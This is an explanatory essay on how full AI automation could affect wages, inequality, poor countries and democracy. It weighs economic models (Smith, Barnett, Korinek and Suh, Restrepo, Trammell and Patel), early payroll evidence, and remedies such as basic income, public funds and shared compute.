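At the start, *k* and *Y* are both 1. If capital grows 100-fold, output rises to 4.6², or about 21, and the labour share falls to 0.6 / 4.6, or about 13%. But workers receive this smaller share of an income 21 times as large, so their wages rise about 4.6-fold. Capital owners receive 46 times as much as before.

These workers might struggle to buy a house if owners wanted the same land, and they would have far less money than the owners to spend on politics. But they could buy much more of most things than before.

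If the elasticity were 0.5, the same growth in capital would raise the labour share to 99%, because extra machines would be nearly useless without more people to run them. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think the past was closer to this case. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) cites a review of 77 studies that found machines to be poor substitutes for labour in the United States. Trammell and Patel expect advanced AI and robots to change that.

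### When a machine sets the wage

In both calculations, extra machines raise wages because each worker has more equipment. But wages can fall when a machine does the worker's job. If the machine does an hour of that job for $2, no employer will pay a person more than $2, even if that person needs $8 an hour for rent and food. A minimum wage of $8 would not help, since the employer would use the machine.

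Two dollars might buy more than it does today. If automation cut the cost of living by 90%, someone who used to need $8 an hour could manage on 80 cents. Rent is the cost least likely to fall, because the amount of land in the middle of a city is fixed.

### Comparative advantage and the price of machine time

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI did everything better than they did. He bases this on comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do the work that means giving up the least valuable alternative. For example, an investor who types faster than his secretary still pays the secretary to type, because he earns more by spending that time on deals.

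In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in a one-hour doctor's appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same computing power could produce $2,000 of value doing electrical engineering. Its owner would give up $1,000 of value by using it for the appointment, so the human doctor keeps the job.

The example works only if there is too little computing power for both uses. Suppose companies build data centres until they run out of $2,000 engineering jobs, then $1,000 ones, so that the last unit of computing power earns only $5. An appointment with the AI doctor then costs about $5. If the human doctor's appointment is worth a fifth as much, nobody pays more than $1 for it. The doctor still has a comparative advantage in medicine and still has a job, but the job doesn't pay enough to live on.

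Smith replies that abundant AI would make society richer, and a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for it, so machine time would never become cheap. But higher demand keeps a price up only if supply cannot keep pace. Salt is cheap even in rich countries, where people could afford to pay far more for it. If companies can always build more chips at a steady cost, competition will push the price of machine time towards that cost.

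When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that he had described a possibility, which depended on a limit that applied to AI but not to people. Chips might be such a limit, since the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years. Energy and land are not, because people need them too. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they lost their place in cities once their owners had more profitable uses for the land and labour that horses required. Smith therefore favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land people need.

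Matthew Barnett answers the general argument in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). Comparative advantage shows that both sides gain from trade, he writes, but not that the gain is large enough to feed anyone. He uses a standard equation for output:

*Y* = *A* *L*^*a* *K*^*b* *W*^*c*

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital, *W* is land or another resource that nobody can make more of, and *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. AI that can do any job counts as extra labour. Suppose *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.1. If AI multiplies labour by ten and nothing else changes, wages fall by 68%. If capital also grows tenfold, wages fall by only 21%, and a 26% increase in *A* would offset that fall.

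Barnett thinks technology could keep wages up for many years. But it must eventually run into physical limits, and scarce land would then pull wages down. In the past, wages could not stay below what people needed to survive, because workers would starve and the shortage of labor would push wages back up. If AI can replace those workers, wages could fall as low as the cost of running the AI, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person.

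Whether Smith or Barnett is right therefore depends on whether machine time stays scarce. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. It also estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open ones. Even 171 million agents working around the clock would work only as many hours as about 855 million people, roughly a quarter of the world's workforce. Machine time would therefore stay scarce for a while if only leading models could replace workers, but not if efficient ones were good enough.

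### Three models of full automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines first take over the tasks that need the least computation. This lowers wages by crowding people into the remaining tasks, but investment raises wages by providing more machines for people to work with. The economists simulated four scenarios.

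| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise with output, by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the last task |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

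In this model, a collapse means that a worker ends up earning no more than a machine that does the same work. With the values Korinek and Suh chose, wages fall by nearly two-thirds from their starting level, but the economy goes on to grow by 18% a year. If 10% of income goes to the owners of scarce resources such as minerals or land, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. But wages could keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests.

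Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, reaches a more cheerful result about wages. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AI can do any work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Machines eventually do all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and food. A person's wage then approaches a ceiling:

wage = *A* × *c*

Here *A* is the output that one more unit of computing power would add, and *c* is the computing power needed to do the hardest part of the person's job. Both settle at fixed values, so wages stop growing while output continues to rise. The labour share therefore falls towards zero.

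Restrepo argues that total wages would still be no lower than before AI. If they fell below that level, workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and earn more. The argument is about total wages, so some workers could lose badly while others gained. It also fails if land or energy is scarce, because the zone would have to outbid the data centres for them.

The two models conflict less than they seem to, because they start from different economies. Restrepo's comparison starts from an economy that runs on human work alone. Korinek and Suh start with workers whose wages are already high because they have plenty of equipment, and the collapse lowers those wages to what people in the model would earn with no machines. Wages could therefore be "no worse than before" by Restrepo's comparison and still be far lower than what workers earned with that equipment.

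Restrepo's endpoint also seems some way off, judging by his own figures. He puts the human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and all the world's computers at about 10²¹. Even at the low figure, eight billion brains would have about 80,000 times the computing power of all those computers. If computing power doubled every seven months, the recent pace for AI chips, computers would take more than nine years to catch up. The brain estimates are very rough, and an efficient AI might need much less computation than a brain.

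Neither model deals with who owns the machines. Korinek and Suh assume a single typical household that owns all the capital, so nobody in their model can lose their wages and be left with no income. Trammell and Patel focus on ownership. If machines could replace all labour, nearly all income would go to owners of capital, and incomes would become at least as unequal as wealth. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if everyone has the same to 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

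About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. Many others have most of their wealth in a house, which would earn little in an automated economy. Trammell and Patel expect the wealth gap to keep widening because rich people save more and can invest in private companies that are closed to small investors. Such companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

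*Dos Capital*, a critique of their essay, objects that this long-run forecast requires several unlikely things to be true at once, including a world stable enough for families to keep their fortunes for generations. That is a good objection to predictions about the twenty-second century, but it doesn't help the quarter of Americans who own nothing today and would have no income as soon as their wages fell.

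In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse but most people to become much better off anyway, because wages are only one source of income. They wrote it for their company, Mechanize, which aims to automate work. Their conclusion is consistent with all three models, but only for people who own something or receive payments from those who do.

### What payroll records show so far

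The best current data come from ADP, the largest American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed millions of workers at ADP's customers through June 2026 and found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the economy. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap for young workers had widened steadily since the economists first reported it in August 2025.

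Others dispute the cause. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Interest rates began to rise in 2022, and other researchers found that hiring of young people in exposed American and British jobs began to weaken the same year, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, so AI can hardly explain the start of the decline. But interest rates don't easily explain why the gap continued to widen in 2026, or why the decline didn't affect older people in the same occupations.

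*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours. It linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours, and ruled out average changes of more than about 2%, even where employers encouraged people to use chatbots. The surveys ended in 2024, before AI agents could do much, so the Danish and American findings may both be right for their periods. The research is still at an early stage, as the title of Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* (2026) suggests.

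None of these studies can test what would happen under full automation. A graduate who can't get a job in customer service can still look for one in a hospital or a restaurant, but under full automation those jobs would be disappearing too. Normal wages are also weak evidence against a later collapse, because wages in Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario rise at first. Better evidence would come from an occupation in which AI had taken over the whole job. If people's pay there was close to the cost of the AI, and fell each time that cost fell, the AI's cost would be determining their wages.

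### What oil states suggest

Drago and Laine predict, based on a comparison with oil states, that governments will neglect people whose work they don't need. For decades, political scientists have studied a related question: whether oil money makes a country less democratic.

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that it does. Among 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after Ross accounted for income, religion and region. He suggested that this is because governments with oil money can keep taxes low, buy support and afford larger security forces, and because their people are less likely to move into the industrial and office jobs that help citizens organise.

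Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that oil-rich countries might have been undemocratic for other reasons. Saudi Arabia, for example, was not a democracy before anyone found oil there. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they compared each country with itself over time, using data going back as far as 1800. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil or minerals, and some of their results suggested that countries became more democratic.

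In reply, *The Big Oil Change* (2014), by Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross, found that oil did hinder democracy after governments took over many of their oil industries in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had taken much of the profit from oil.

If they are right, a government that collects AI profits directly is a greater danger to democracy than one that has to tax many private companies, though private owners bring dangers of their own. Haber and Menaldo's result gives established democracies some reason for hope, as does Norway, which had strong institutions before it had oil. But even the worst oil states still need people as soldiers, police and doctors, so they don't show how a government would behave if it needed nobody.

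### Countries without compute

Poor countries have usually caught up by putting cheap labour to work with imported machines and methods. If machines no longer needed workers, cheap labour would no longer attract factories. Trammell and Patel expect catch-up growth to slow or end, which would leave each country's income per person roughly in proportion to the capital it already had.

The change might come later in poor countries than in rich ones. A machine that costs $2 an hour does not replace someone who earns $1, so a clothing worker in Ethiopia might keep her job longer than one in Italy. Office work sold abroad is more vulnerable, because a foreign customer can switch to an AI agent without building anything. In the Philippines, call centres and similar businesses that do this kind of work employ more than 1.5 million people.

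Open-weight models would let these countries use AI without owning much compute. A clinic in Malawi could get excellent medical advice for very little money. But patients would still have to pay for imported medicine, and cheap advice would not help them do that if the country's workers had nothing to sell abroad.

Minerals and energy could provide some income. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf partly because of its oil. But natural resources bring in only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

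A worker who loses her job in California can at least vote for the government that taxes Google, but a worker in Manila cannot. Rich countries spend about a fifth of their national income on pensions, health care and other social programmes at home, and in 2024 they gave about a third of 1% of it in foreign aid. Unless that changes, whole countries are more likely to be shut out of the economy than workers in rich ones.

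### Taxes and transfers

The simplest remedy is to tax those who gain from AI and pay everyone an income. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 267 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, or about a tenth of what the country now produces. If AI multiplied output by ten, the same payments would take about 1% of output.

Trials have tested how such payments affect work. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped fund, gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month. In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly has promised people in some villages about 75 cents a day for 12 years. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported in 2023 that, after two years, these recipients were not working less overall, and more of them had their own businesses.

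If machines did the work, it would hardly matter whether a basic income made people work less, which is what its critics worry about most. The basic income trials can't show whether a government would keep paying, because charities or donors provided the money and nobody had to raise taxes.

Collecting the tax is harder than paying out the money. *The economics of transformative AI*, a talk by Anton Korinek, points out that tax systems are designed for people who earn income from work. If wages collapsed, governments would have to tax capital, which can move abroad. Trammell and Patel describe an investor with equal amounts in two countries who sends all her new investment to the one with lower taxes. That country would have twice as much of her capital as the other after about a decade at a 5% return, but in less than a year at a 100% return.

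They therefore want governments to coordinate their taxes on capital, and to tax large inheritances especially, since people seem to care less about money they leave to others than about money they will spend themselves. Land can't move abroad, but land and minerals earn only about 5% of income, so a tax on them could not raise more than that.

### Public funds that own companies

A government can also own part of the companies and share the profits. Norway's oil fund holds about $2 trillion in foreign shares and other assets, more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. The government aims to spend about 3% of it a year, or some $10,000 a person, mostly on public services. Alaska's smaller fund pays a dividend directly to residents, which was $1,000 in 2025. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found in 2022 that the payments had not reduced the number of Alaskans with jobs, though more of them worked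 part time.

A fund would have to be enormous to replace wages in a large country. At a 3% return, paying every American adult $1,000 a month would take about $107 trillion, more than the value of all the country's listed companies. At a 15% return, which is conceivable in a fast-growing automated economy, $21 trillion would be enough. So a government could start with a much smaller fund if it bought shares before that growth began.

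Altman proposed one way to do this in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value each year, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land. He estimated that every American adult could receive $13,500 a year within a decade. Companies could not avoid such a tax by reporting low profits, though they could still move abroad.

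Whoever runs the government controls a public fund's shares, so if the fund owned half of the AI industry, a president might gain the power over the industry that the fund was meant to spread among citizens. Separate accounts in people's own names would avoid this. The United States has begun offering these on a tiny scale, with a $1,000 investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028.

### Public and shared compute

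Altman has also suggested giving everyone a share of computing power, which they could use, sell or donate. Restrepo mentions a similar idea, in which society treats computing power as a public resource and distributes the returns.

An equal share of the world's AI compute would be worth very little today. Dividing the 15 million H100 equivalents that existed at the beginning of 2026 among everyone in the world would give each person one chip for about two and a half minutes a day. At a rent of $2.50 an hour, that comes to about $40 a year. The share could become valuable if most of the world's income came from compute. But if chips became cheap and land or energy became scarce, the income would go to the owners of land or energy instead, so a fund with stakes in many industries would be safer.

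In 2023 an American task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a shared AI resource for researchers. Public compute like this helps universities and small companies compete with large companies, and it might keep some people's skills valuable for longer. But it would do little for someone who has no use for an AI agent and needs to pay the rent.

### Could voters keep the payments?

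A pessimist would say that political power depends on economic power. Trammell and Patel discuss one account of history in which democracy spread because industrial workers were essential and could organise. If their work stopped mattering, the rich would have less reason to respect their votes. Scheve and Stasavage found that war mobilisation raised inheritance taxes while wider voting rights had little effect, which supports this view.

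In 2016 Alaska's governor halved the annual dividend the state pays its residents, to about $1,000, because oil revenue had fallen. Politicians have argued over its size every year since. Alaskans could vote and most of them had jobs, yet they could not protect a popular payment from a budget crisis. Competition between countries adds to the pressure to cut such payments, because a country that pays generously has less left for new factories and may fall behind one that doesn't.

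Pensioners give some reason for optimism, because they show that votes can protect income even when people cannot threaten to stop working. Most pensioners no longer work, but governments rarely dare to cut their pensions because retired people vote in large numbers. They are an imperfect model for people whom nobody needs, though, since they paid into the system when they worked and have children who still work.

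Trammell and Patel add that redistribution could become easier under full automation. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn to encourage them to work hard, but that reason would disappear. Voters also tend to think inherited wealth is less deserved than wages. The cost of redistribution would be small compared with the new wealth, so the rich might rather pay than face an angry majority.

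More disturbingly, they suggest that people whose work is no longer needed might keep some power through their ability to cause damage. They hope this power would be enough to give people a say but not enough to devastate the world. It is hard to see how anyone could design that balance, and a ruler with automated police would try to remove the threat instead.

A third possibility is that payments last without democracy, but the ruler decides who receives them. This has happened in the Gulf monarchies, where rulers have paid citizens generously for decades without giving them much of a vote. Only about one in ten people in Qatar is a citizen, and migrant workers in the Gulf are mostly excluded from these benefits and have to leave if nobody employs them.

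People have the most leverage while their work is still needed, so they would find it easier to secure an income before full automation than after it. Shares in their own names would also be harder to take away than a yearly payment, because a government would have to seize property from millions of people rather than stop funding the payment. But people can sell shares, and without wages, a family that spent its capital could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore think governments might have to limit how fast people spend what they own.
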